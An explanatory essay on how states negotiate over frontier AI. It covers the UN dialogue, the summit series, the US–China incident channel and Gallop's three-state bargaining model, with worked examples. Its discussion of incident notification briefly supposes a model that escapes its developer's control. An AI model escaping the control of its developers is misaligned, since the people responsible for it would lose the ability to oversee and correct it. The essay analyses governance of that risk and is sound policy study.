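# How many-state negotiations over frontier AI are made, kept and broken

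## What states are negotiating about, and in which forums

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies in a few states build them. Since Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments have negotiated over these models in pairs, in small groups and in forums open to every state. By December 2026 they had created a UN dialogue, a UN scientific panel, a series of summits held in different countries and a US–China channel for AI incidents. None of their agreements had set a binding limit on what a frontier developer may build.

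Governments treat frontier AI as an international matter because a person in one state can use a model built in another to attack computers in a third. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review by more than 100 experts, covers this danger and that of biological weapons. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to *International Report Maps AI Safety Landscape* (2026), a press release in Vietnam Investment Review. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Competition also makes states depend on each other's choices, because a government that slows its own developers lowers the danger for everyone but is alone in losing trade and military strength.

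### Which states hold frontier capability

The United States and China dominate frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution). The latest report of AI100, a Stanford University study published every five years, describes frontier development as concentrated among a small number of American and Chinese actors (summarised in Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Britain and France are far behind, with the American-owned Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris.

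How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* gives the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers. On the usual reading of such scores, that 39-point gap means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. In September, President Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The two estimates could both be right, since votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to performance on the hardest tasks. The size of the lead matters to the talks because a government that believes it is far ahead has less reason to accept limits.

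The same Stanford survey puts the United States first and China second in the number of data centres, with fairly high counts in Canada, Russia, Australia, Brazil and parts of Europe. These counts are weaker evidence than the supercomputer shares, because a small server hall and a large training site each count once.

The chip supply involves more states. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekanın güncel durumunu açıklayan 12 grafik*, a Turkish summary of the AI Index, reports that the American company Nvidia designs the hardware behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Other companies manufacture its chips. TSMC makes the most advanced ones in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. This gives Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea some bargaining power, even though none of them hosts an AI developer at the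 American or Chinese level.

### What they bargain over

Six matters recur in the talks.

- Limits on development. A limit might cap the computing power that goes into a model, or oblige developers to stop when a model reaches a dangerous ability. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister and Finland's president proposed exploring an institution that could, among other tasks, convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", and more than 20 leaders endorsed their call, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) recounts. Trump told reporters the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
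- Testing and evaluation. The Norwegian–Finnish call would make independent safety tests mandatory before deployment. American policy is voluntary: under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access before a release. With China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected no more than an exchange of good practice on testing, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), an aggregator's account of his prepared remarks.
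- Incident notification. Governments discuss who must warn whom when a model causes serious harm or escapes control. They also need a common definition of an incident. Without one, as participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out, reports from different jurisdictions do not add up to a usable picture.
- Military use. The dispute is mostly over how much human control to require. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine, as the record of the vote shows in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.
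- Access to chips and models. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and the quarrel over those controls was still open when the two presidents met in November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. America's partners worry about access too. Many of them sought reassurance after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, a model by the American company Anthropic.
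- Aid to states that lack computing power, skills or connections. Diplomats call this capacity-building. It includes training, infrastructure and a share in the technology itself.

States rank these matters differently. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This difference has caused suspicion. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN text from which the dialogue grew, told the podcast host Goldberg that some developing countries had asked richer ones, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?" She has since seen more agreement that safety needs discussion. The United Nations Foundation's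 *AI Governance* (2026) describes another disagreement in the Compact negotiations, where some states wanted light rules that would leave room for innovation and others wanted stronger safeguards for human rights.

The six matters also differ in how much one side's gain is the other's loss. An early warning about a runaway model can help both the sender and the receiver. A shipment of advanced chips to China helps China and, in Washington's view, erodes the American lead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments discuss shared technical dangers and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. That would make agreement easier but would leave out much of what China and many poorer states want.

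### The terms of the analysis

Talks are bilateral when two states hold them, as the United States and China did when they agreed on the incident channel in September 2026. They are minilateral when a small chosen group takes part. At its June summit in France, for example, the G7, a club of rich democracies, discussed AI supply chains and the sharing of incident reports. Talks are multilateral when many states take part, usually in a forum open to all. The clearest example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which each of the 193 member states has a seat. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among so many is "almost impossible". Yet those same states had created the Dialogue and its scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, according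 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, most likely because a forum for discussion required very little of them.

Some forums are hard to classify. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was multilateral by attendance, with delegates from over 100 countries according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. But each summit's host largely sets the agenda, and the series has only an ad hoc secretariat to carry work from one summit to the next, a weakness that *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to fix.

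A state's outside option is what it gets without an agreement, and it rejects any deal worth less to it than that. Trump described the American outside option after the September summit: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." If the United States expects to stay ahead without a deal, a deal that would end its lead has to offer something large in return.

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its outside option. Suppose two states are negotiating how many days' notice each must give the other before it releases a new frontier model. State A would benefit from the other's warnings, but a long wait would cost its companies sales, so it will accept only a notice period under 30 days. State B needs time to test its defences and will accept only a period over 14 days. Any period between 14 and 30 days is in the range. If A's companies pull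 further ahead and A will now accept no more than 10 days, the range is empty, and better drafting cannot produce a deal that both states prefer to walking away.

A veto player is an actor whose consent a decision requires. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI on 24 November 2026, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. The draft needed only a majority, so none of the 57 opponents was a veto player. Each would have been one under a consensus rule, which lets a text through only if no participating state objects. Bodies within a state can also be veto players, such as a legislature that must approve a treaty before it binds the country.

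A majority of the Assembly could adopt a text calling for limits on frontier development over American objections, but if the United States ignored it, the limits would not cover about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The same majority could do far more about capacity-building, because many of those willing to give or receive help already take part in the Assembly.

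States therefore face two separate problems, reaching an agreement and keeping it. To reach one, they have to find a text inside the bargaining range and get every veto player to accept it. Keeping it is hard because a state may gain by cheating. Suppose several states agree to train no model above a certain size. Each may prefer that all of them stop rather than none, and each may still do best if the others stop while it carries on in secret. This is free-riding, enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself. An incident channel is easier to agree on than a limit on training, because it leaves each side's programme alone, but to keep it a government must report that its own developer has lost control of something, even when it would prefer that nobody knew. The two problems also interact, since a government that expects the others to cheat will value a deal less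 and may refuse to sign it.

### The tracks in December 2026

The table lists the main negotiating tracks and dates each result, because some are much older than others. The November entry for the US–China track rests on Bessent's spoken account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) set that account beside a vaguer Chinese version. The available accounts of the Russian draft trace back to Russian officials. Its sponsors left out military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН*, a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

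| Track | Who takes part | How decisions are made | Result and date | Binding? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Incident channel, September 2026; oral account of a shared view on human control of military AI, 19 November 2026 | No treaty; leaders' statements | CBS News; Rediff |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, with invited guests | Consensus among leaders | Nine declarations, one on child safety online, June 2026 | No | Tanner and colleagues |
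| Pax Silica, on supply chains | 24 signatories, led by the United States | States join by signing a declaration | Ten new partners, June 2026 | No | Tanner and colleagues |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 signatories, led by China | States join by signing the founding agreement | Signing in Shanghai, July 2026 | Founding agreement only; no clear commitments on AI | Tanner and colleagues |
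| Norwegian–Finnish call | More than 20 leaders | Leaders endorse a common text | Call for mandatory testing and incident reports, September 2026 | No | The Irish Times |
| AI summit series | Over 100 countries at the latest summit | Host sets the agenda; states choose whether to endorse | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | No | Velasco and colleagues; IAPS |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discussion, with an equal seat for each government | First session, July 2026; next in May 2027 | No | Tanner and colleagues |
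| UN General Assembly, civilian AI | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Committee approved the Russian draft 79–57, 24 November 2026 | No; a recommendation | 72news.ru |
| UN General Assembly, military AI | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Further exchanges in Geneva approved 167–5, December 2025 | No; a recommendation | United Nations |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus | Talks put off until 2028, November 2026 | No treaty yet | 72news.ru |

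Binding law on AI exists outside these tracks. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in its market, but it is the law of one bloc. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not cap what developers may build.

### Two verdicts on the record

People who follow these talks closely disagree about how much they have achieved. The Brookings briefing summarises a closed discussion in July 2026, where officials and experts spoke without attribution. Their views of the UN Dialogue were mixed but broadly constructive. Several were positive, saying that the scientific panel had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and that governments of poorer countries had their first real chance to shape the direction of the rules. Others found its discussions abstract, and participants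 noted that the Assembly had authorised only one more session.

The harsher judgement comes from the AI100 report of November 2026. International consultations on AI safety "brought no progress", in the words of Коммерсантъ's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), and the declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on norms. The AI100 panel was also pessimistic that the leading states would observe any rules they did agree on. Kommersant was relaying a Japanese newspaper's account, and its headline refers to a five-year cycle of talks, although the talks began in 2023 and five years is the interval between AI100 reports. The list of findings that Smith reproduces is milder, describing fragmented governance with "little international consensus".

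The two groups disagree partly because they were counting different things. The Brookings participants gave credit for new institutions and a shared description of the risks, while the AI100 panel looked for rules that change what states do. The table supports AI100 by that stricter test, at least on frontier development. But "no progress" overstates the case, because in 2023 there was no UN panel, no universal forum and no US–China incident channel.

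AI100 and the Brookings participants nearly agree on the role of the United States and China. AI100 holds that rules to remove the risks are possible only if the two countries cooperate. The Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything of substance that autumn unless the two cooperated on specific issues, such as the response to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two months later the two countries agreed on their incident channel, a narrow step of roughly that kind, without the other 191 members of the UN.

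## Why a deal can exist for two states and not for three

The United States and China needed only each other's consent to set up their incident channel. Adding parties slows talks and can also make a deal impossible. Two states that know each other's strength and can trust each other's promises always have some deal that both prefer to a damaging conflict, but three such states may have none. Political scientists worked this out for war. A government that walks away from AI talks is more likely to race on, tighten export controls or sabotage a rival, so the results apply only to the extent that those options resemble war.

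### What two states can always find

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is so expensive. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand to whatever terms the war would produce and keep what they would have spent on fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each party on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as $31 and $69.

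The general version puts the issue on a scale from 0 to 1, where state A wants 1 and state B wants 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner gets its favourite outcome. War costs A c_A and costs B c_B, so it is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both states prefer any settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This bargaining range has width c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war costs both sides something. A higher chance of winning gets A a better deal but does not remove the range. If A has a 90% chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, both states prefer any settlement between 0.8 and 1 to fighting.

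Fearon thinks this requires only weak assumptions. The states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Their leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain half share. The issue must be divisible, or the states must be able to make it divisible with payments.

On this account, two things can still stop two states from settling. The first is that each state knows more about its own strength and determination than its opponent does, and has reason to exaggerate both. If each party to the $100 is sure that it will win, each values the fight at $80, and no split can give both that much. The second is that one state may gain by breaking the deal later, so the other cannot trust it even if both prefer it today. An essay from a research institute of the University of California, IGCC (2025), still describes war as a failure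 of bargaining and calls this the modern paradigm.

### How a third state removes the guarantee

In *More dangerous than dyads* (2016), Max Gallop, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde, found that the guarantee of a deal depends on there being only two states (a dyad). His model assumes full information and perfect enforcement, which rules out both of Fearon's obstacles. Three states dispute a single policy that will apply to all of them. Each has an ideal point on a line, a military capability k and a cost of war c. A state's payoff is 1 minus the distance between the final policy and its ideal point, minus c if it fights. Its chance of winning a war is its share of the combined capability of the states fighting. The winner sets the policy at its ideal point, and the policy also binds any state that stayed out.

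Gallop also removes bad diplomacy as an explanation. The offer comes from outside, as if from a mediator who cares only about peace. If any offer would keep all three states from fighting, the mediator makes one. Otherwise the offer is the middle state's ideal point.

Each state compares the offer, x, with what it could expect from attacking either of the others. Put state 1's ideal point at 0, state 2's at s₂ and state 3's further along at s₃. For offers between 0 and s₃, and leaving aside for now whether the third state would join a war, the acceptance conditions are these:

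- State 1 accepts if x ≤ min[s₂k₂/(k₁+k₂), s₃k₃/(k₁+k₃)] + c₁.
- State 2 accepts if x is no further from s₂ than min[s₂k₁/(k₁+k₂), (s₃−s₂)k₃/(k₂+k₃)] + c₂.
- State 3 accepts if x ≥ s₃ − min[s₃k₁/(k₁+k₃), (s₃−s₂)k₂/(k₂+k₃)] − c₃.

Each fraction is the chance of losing a particular war multiplied by the distance between the resulting policy and the loser's ideal point. The formula takes the "min" because a state picks the more favourable of its two possible wars.

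This example applies Gallop's inequalities to hypothetical numbers. Suppose three states are negotiating a shared limit on AI training, with strictness measured from 0 (no limit) to 1 (a complete halt). State 1 wants 0, state 2 wants 0.5 and state 3 wants 1. They have equal capabilities, and war would lower each state's payoff by 0.1.

State 1's best war is against state 2. State 1 has an even chance of winning, and the policy would be 0 if it won and 0.5 if it lost, for an average of 0.25. Allowing for the losses from fighting, state 1 will accept any offer up to 0.35. State 3's best war is also against state 2 and would produce an average policy of 0.75, so with the same allowance state 3 will accept nothing below 0.65. State 2 would accept anything from 0.15 to 0.85, but no offer is acceptable to both state 1 and state 3.

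| States in the dispute | Offers that each of them prefers to a two-state war |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 alone | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| 1 and 3 alone | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 alone | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| All three | None |

Each pair of states has a range of deals both would accept, but the ranges do not overlap. States 1 and 3 want opposite things, yet they could still settle if they were alone. Adding state 2, a moderate, prevents their deal because each of them can then target a state whose victory would be half as bad for it as a victory by the opposite extreme.

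Two states judge an offer against the same war, and settling saves them the cost of that war. In this three-state example, state 1 judges the offer against a war that would produce 0.25, and state 3 against a different war that would produce 0.75. No deal exists because the gap between those outcomes is 0.5, while the combined cost of fighting is only 0.2. If war cost each state 0.25, the limits of what states 1 and 3 would accept would meet at 0.5, and a deal would exist again.

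The number of these comparisons grows quickly as states are added. Two states have two conditions to meet, one for each state. Three states have six, because each state has two possible targets, and ten states would have ninety. Many of these conditions would be easy to meet, since a weak or distant state may have no attractive target, but if any two conflict, no deal can satisfy them all.

### When the threat of joining keeps the peace

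The model so far assumes that the third state stands aside while the other two fight. Gallop then lets the third state choose whether to join, and if it does, all three fight for their own ideal points. Giving it this choice can restore peace.

In the example, suppose the offer is 0.5 and state 1 is considering an attack on state 2. State 1 would get 0.65 from a two-state war, against 0.50 from the offer, so it would attack if it expected state 3 to stay out. But state 3 would join. Staying out would leave it with 0.25 on average, because the policy would end up at 0 or 0.5, both far from what it wants. Joining would give it a one-in-three chance of setting the policy itself, and it would get 0.40 after subtracting its losses from the war. State 1 would also get 0.40 from a three-state war, less than from the offer, so it accepts 0.5 if it foresees that state 3 would join. State 1 would likewise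 join a war that state 3 started, so peace can hold even though no offer beats two-state war for everyone.

This symmetrical case is always peaceful. When war costs each state less than 0.25, bystanders are willing to join and the threat works. When it costs more, the states can find a deal that needs no threat.

Deterrence fails in more lopsided cases. In Gallop's example, state 2 is three times as strong as either of the others and has its ideal point at 0.1, close to state 1's. Fighting reduces state 2's payoff by 0.5 and the others' by only 0.1. The prospect of state 3 joining a war makes state 1 more willing to compromise, but state 1 will still accept no offer above 0.36. State 3 will accept nothing below 0.40, because it knows that state 2 would lose too much by defending state 1. Any offer below 0.40 therefore leads state 3 to attack state 1 while state 2 stays out, and any offer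 of 0.40 or more leads state 1 to attack state 2, with state 3 joining in.

Gallop sees working deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China tolerates moderate policies because it expects the United States to intervene. His example of failure is Lebanon in 1982, when Syria could neither deter an Israeli invasion nor let one pass without a response. These historical parallels illustrate what the equilibria might look like in practice, but they don't test the model, because anyone who knows the outcome can choose preferences and costs that fit it.

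How often does the trouble arise? Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of costs, capabilities and ideal points, and 75,051 of them ended in war, about 1.1%. That figure describes his grid of numbers and says nothing about how often real talks fail. The patterns within it are more useful:

- War was more common when the ideal points lay further apart, with some exceptions in the middle of the range, where a wider spread may persuade a reluctant bystander to join and so deter the attack.
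- War was less common when capabilities were unequal. In this model a balance of power is more dangerous than the dominance of one state.

These combinations all had three states, so the simulation cannot show what happens with a fourth. In his dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory*, Gallop (2015) extended the model to any number of states and reported that the results held and in many cases grew stronger. As separate evidence, he counted real disputes and found that those involving more than two states also carried a greater risk of war.

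Another version of the model adds alliances by treating two states that fight together as stronger than the sum of their capabilities. If this added strength is small, it changes little. If it is larger, wars are rarer but those that occur draw in more states. A very large bonus nearly restores the two-state guarantee, because the dispute then effectively has two sides.

Gallop concludes that better information can only help keep the peace between two states, but that among three with no acceptable deal, a mistake may keep the peace, for instance if a state overestimates the strength of the moderates. This could give a government a reason to stay vague about how it would respond to sabotage of a neighbour's data centres, but vagueness would be a poor general policy for AI because it also feeds the exaggeration and suspicion that Fearon identified.

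### Dividing a good and sharing a policy

Gallop's result applies to disputes over a common policy. When three states are instead dividing an excludable good, meaning one that a state can have only if others do not, he finds that a peaceful division always exists. Suppose three equal states each hold a third of the good, and a war between two of them puts only their own shares at stake. An attacker would have an even chance of ending up with two thirds or nothing, which averages out to the third it already holds. Since fighting also causes losses, no state gains by attacking. The same reasoning works for unequal states if each one's share matches its strength.

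A common policy cannot be divided this way. If a shared limit on training becomes stricter, it becomes stricter for every state. Negotiators cannot give state 1 a lax limit and state 3 a strict one when state 3's whole concern is what state 1 might build. In the models in Gallop's dissertation, disputes over territory were more peaceful than disputes over policy once more than two states were involved. This surprised Gallop, since one might expect states to fight harder for their homeland than for a policy.

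Of the six matters that governments raise in AI talks, some are excludable goods and others are common policies. Chips are excludable, because a processor installed in one country's data centre is not available to another, and a quota for chip exports can be split almost as finely as money. Training places, infrastructure grants and access to a company's models are much the same. A cap on the computing power behind any single model is a common policy, and so is a ban on AI in nuclear command. Mandatory testing before release is also a common policy, though it looks domestic, because a model that one country fails to test can harm people in all of them. A definition of "incident" is common to everyone who uses it, but governments' preferences may be so similar that the choice hardly matters. By Gallop's logic, states in many-state talks should find it easier to share out chips than to agree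 on how far development may go.

Negotiators can make part of a common policy divisible, for example by replacing a single cap with a separate allowance of computing power for each state. They can then bargain over shares, but the policy still has a common element, because every government has to care how dangerous the others' allowances are.

In Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014), three states have full information, nothing changes over time, and the states always avoid war. This seems to contradict Gallop. The results probably differ because Krainin's states bargain over shares of a total payoff, which can be divided.

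*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray 2010) concludes, contrary to Gallop, that divisible resources are dangerous and public goods are stabilising. Ray studies groups within a society, any of which might rise against the rest. Members of a small group have a lot to gain per head from seizing something like oil revenue, so they fight harder than their numbers would suggest. In Ray's simplest case, the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, and the conflict destroys none of the prize. A group with a tenth of the population then wins a quarter of the time, and its expected gain, after subtracting the cost of its effort, is worth about 15.6% of the prize. Ten such groups would together need 156% of the prize to stay peaceful, which is more than the government has to give. (The 15.6% and 156% figures are calculated from Ray's formula.) When the prize can only pay for public goods, small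 groups lose this advantage. Ray proves that a peaceful allocation then exists, provided that the opponents of any group can also unite behind a public good of their own.

Ray and Gallop make different assumptions about compensation, and the difference matters for AI. Ray assumes that society can compensate those who dislike the chosen public good, though he notes that peace may be impossible where no compensation would be enough, as with one religion's supremacy over another. Gallop assumes that states cannot compensate each other at all. A dispute over a common limit is therefore hardest to settle when governments have nothing to offer those who want a different limit. The danger Ray describes could arise in talks over chips if blocs form freely and each claims more than its proportional share. Gallop's account seems more accurate when a handful of states act for themselves.

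### Racing, export controls and sabotage in place of war

In these models, war both wastes resources and settles the dispute. The outside options in AI vary in how much they waste and how fully they settle the dispute.

A state may not see the race as a waste, because training frontier models is expensive but also yields products, scientific results and military power. If the contest in Fearon's $100 example brought each party a $10 bonus instead of costing each $20, each would value the contest at $60, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Likewise, two governments that both expect to profit from racing may have no deal on limits, even without a third party. Trump's comments after the September summit suggest that he sees the race this way.

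The main cost of a race may be danger, and a government weighs only the part of that danger that threatens its own citizens. Ray lists a similar problem among the general causes of conflict, which is that those who start a conflict may take much of the gain and bear little of the loss. In Gallop's terms, racing states act on a c that is lower than the true cost to the world, and a low c creates the gap between their demands. A frightening incident could raise c, and in the worked example, a rise from 0.1 to 0.25 makes a deal possible without any threats.

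Export controls have a target, as an attack does, but third states affect them differently. Gallop's bystander joins a war for its own benefit and makes the attack less profitable. A state that makes chips or chip-making machines makes Washington's controls more effective by joining them. This improves what the United States can get without a deal and gives it less reason to compromise. Filling the blocked orders instead would weaken the controls and give the United States more reason to compromise. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can widen or narrow the range of deals that the United States and China would both accept, without taking part in the talks.

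Sabotage most closely resembles the war in the model. One state chooses a target and accepts the downsides, including the risk of retaliation, and other states decide whether to respond. But successful sabotage only delays a rival's project. The saboteur does not win the right to write the rules, and it may have to act again a year later.

Fearon's obstacles are considerable for frontier AI. Companies keep their best models secret for a time, and public estimates of the American lead disagree. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to the approach of artificial superintelligence. It presents private information and commitment problems as sources of a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and puts more weight on commitment problems. This risk exists between two states, even without the third state in Gallop's argument.

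Gallop's numbers cannot be applied to AI because nobody knows how a lead in computing power converts into a chance of winning, or what the winner could impose. His explanation for the failure still applies. Governments in a large forum compare the same text with different alternatives, and each must prefer the text to its own alternative. A state with leading developers compares a limit with racing, a chip supplier compares it with selling to all sides, and a state with neither may compare it with a separate arrangement with one of the leaders.

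### What civil wars show about veto players

Civil wars offer evidence on a related point, because they differ in how many parties have to approve a settlement. Some end within days and others go on for decades. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) attributes this difference to the number of veto players, meaning armed parties that can keep a settlement from ending the war. He tested this explanation on monthly data covering all the parties to civil wars begun since the Second World War. To count as a veto player in the test, a party must have its own preferences about the outcome and a cohesive organisation, as he explains in his chapter *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012).

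Cunningham gives several reasons why more veto players should mean longer wars:

- Fewer agreements are acceptable to all of them, which is the problem in Gallop's model.
- Each party has more opponents whose strength and intentions it must guess.
- Alliances shift during the talks, so a bargain that suited last month's coalition may not suit this month's.
- Each party has an incentive to hold out. If its signature is the last one missing, it can ask for more than it would have got by signing early.

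A civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two, according to Cunningham (2012) in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace*.

Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) offers similar evidence from a different research design. It used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided movements were much more likely to be in a civil war. Cunningham attributes this to worse problems of commitment and information, so her evidence bears more on Fearon's obstacles to reaching a deal than on cases where no deal is acceptable to all sides.

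Both studies use data from real conflicts, where nobody assigned the number of parties at random. A country with four armed organisations may have deeper divisions than a country with two, and a long war gives organisations time to split. Either could explain part of the association. Monthly data help because they track changes in the number of parties during a war, but they cannot remove every hidden difference between countries.

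Civil wars are very different from AI negotiations. Armed groups in one country cannot easily walk away from each other, whereas a state can leave AI talks and carry on much as before. The incentive to hold out probably carries over best, since it requires only a rule that gives each party a veto. The figure of four times has no counterpart in diplomacy. Most of the 193 UN members are also not veto players in Cunningham's sense, because an agreement on frontier development could work without them, though not without the United States and China.

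### Buying agreement

The main counterargument is that more parties also bring more things to trade. A state may accept a clause it dislikes in exchange for another clause or money, and a new party may have something the original parties lack.

Fearon makes a version of this argument for two states. He points out that most international disputes have many dimensions and that states can in principle pay each other or link one issue to another, so almost any dispute can be divided. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Governments already do something like this by rotating the host of AI summits.

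If the states could pay each other, a deal would exist in the worked example. With the shared limit at 0.5, which state 2 likes best, states 1 and 3 each get 0.50 before any payments, but either could get 0.65 by attacking state 2 if nobody else joined. State 2 gets 1.00, and could expect only 0.65 from a war of its own. If it pays 0.15 to each of the others, they have no reason to attack and it still keeps 0.70. This assumes that the states value payments on the same scale as policy, which Gallop does not assume. With payments, a deal exists once war costs each state about 0.083, compared with 0.25 without them.

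The deal is also fragile. The three states need 1.95 between them to prefer peace and have 2.00 to share, so the surplus is 0.05. Payments give Cunningham's hold-outs a reason to demand more. If state 1 demands 0.21 instead of 0.15, state 2 does better by refusing, and the agreement fails although all three could have gained from it.

Mediators are a weaker remedy. Gallop cites research in which they help states overcome poor information, and a mediator who knows what each party will accept can keep them from missing a deal. But his model already includes a perfect mediator, who proposes a peaceful settlement whenever one exists. When none exists, he thinks outsiders can help only by changing what the parties want or by threatening to fight themselves. In AI talks, a host could do a little more by adding money or chips to the package, though it would then be contributing to the deal as well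 as mediating it.

Fearon warns that states often cannot make the trades that theory allows. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The rival houses could in principle have alternated on the throne, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. He suspects that domestic politics, more than the nature of the issues, makes disputes indivisible. A swap of advanced chips for a limit on training could meet similar resistance in Washington, where officials want to protect the American lead.

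MacCarthy and Schonander propose leaving export controls and model access out of the US–China safety talks. This is sensible for an incident channel, because neither side needs much in return for joining one. But a limit on frontier training would require each government to give up far more, and chips and model access are among the few things valuable enough to offer in exchange. Excluding them would therefore make such a limit harder to negotiate.

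## How voting rules and single objectors shape the text

If negotiators have nothing to offer a state in return for its agreement, they have to write a text it will accept anyway, unless the rules let them go ahead without it. Talks on AI use three kinds of rule. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a text. Under majority voting, enough states can adopt one over the objections of the rest. With an opt-in declaration, the drafters publish a text and each state decides whether to sign.

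The same governments would write different texts under each rule. Suppose five states are drafting a limit on AI training, with strictness again running from 0 (no limit) to 1 (a complete halt). The strictest limits the states would each accept are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the drafters want the strictest text they can get. Under consensus they get 0.1, because the most reluctant state will block anything higher. Under majority rule they get 0.6, which three states support. An opt-in text can be as strict as the drafters like, but five states would sign it at 0.1, three at 0.6 and only one at 0.9.

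This invented example covers only the wording. A state that voted against a limit of 0.6, or never signed, may carry on as before.

### Consensus: the Geneva weapons conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty to which governments add separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Since 2014 its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. At the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, they had to decide whether to start negotiating rules. Because the subject was weapons, the conference is evidence of how a consensus rule works, but not of what the same governments would accept on frontier models.

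Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, including a decision to draft a protocol. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, but a government might still block one if it expected other states to judge its weapons by the new rules.

The parties' instructions to their expert group since 2021 show how slowly wording changes under this rule. After the previous review conference, the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed that result mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). A Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). It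 let states that wanted a treaty work on the same document as states that didn't, without settling what kind of instrument it would be.

The objectors also shaped the content. Most states wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Keeping it could leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned in 2025 that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the talks for decades, and the United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus.

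The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike.

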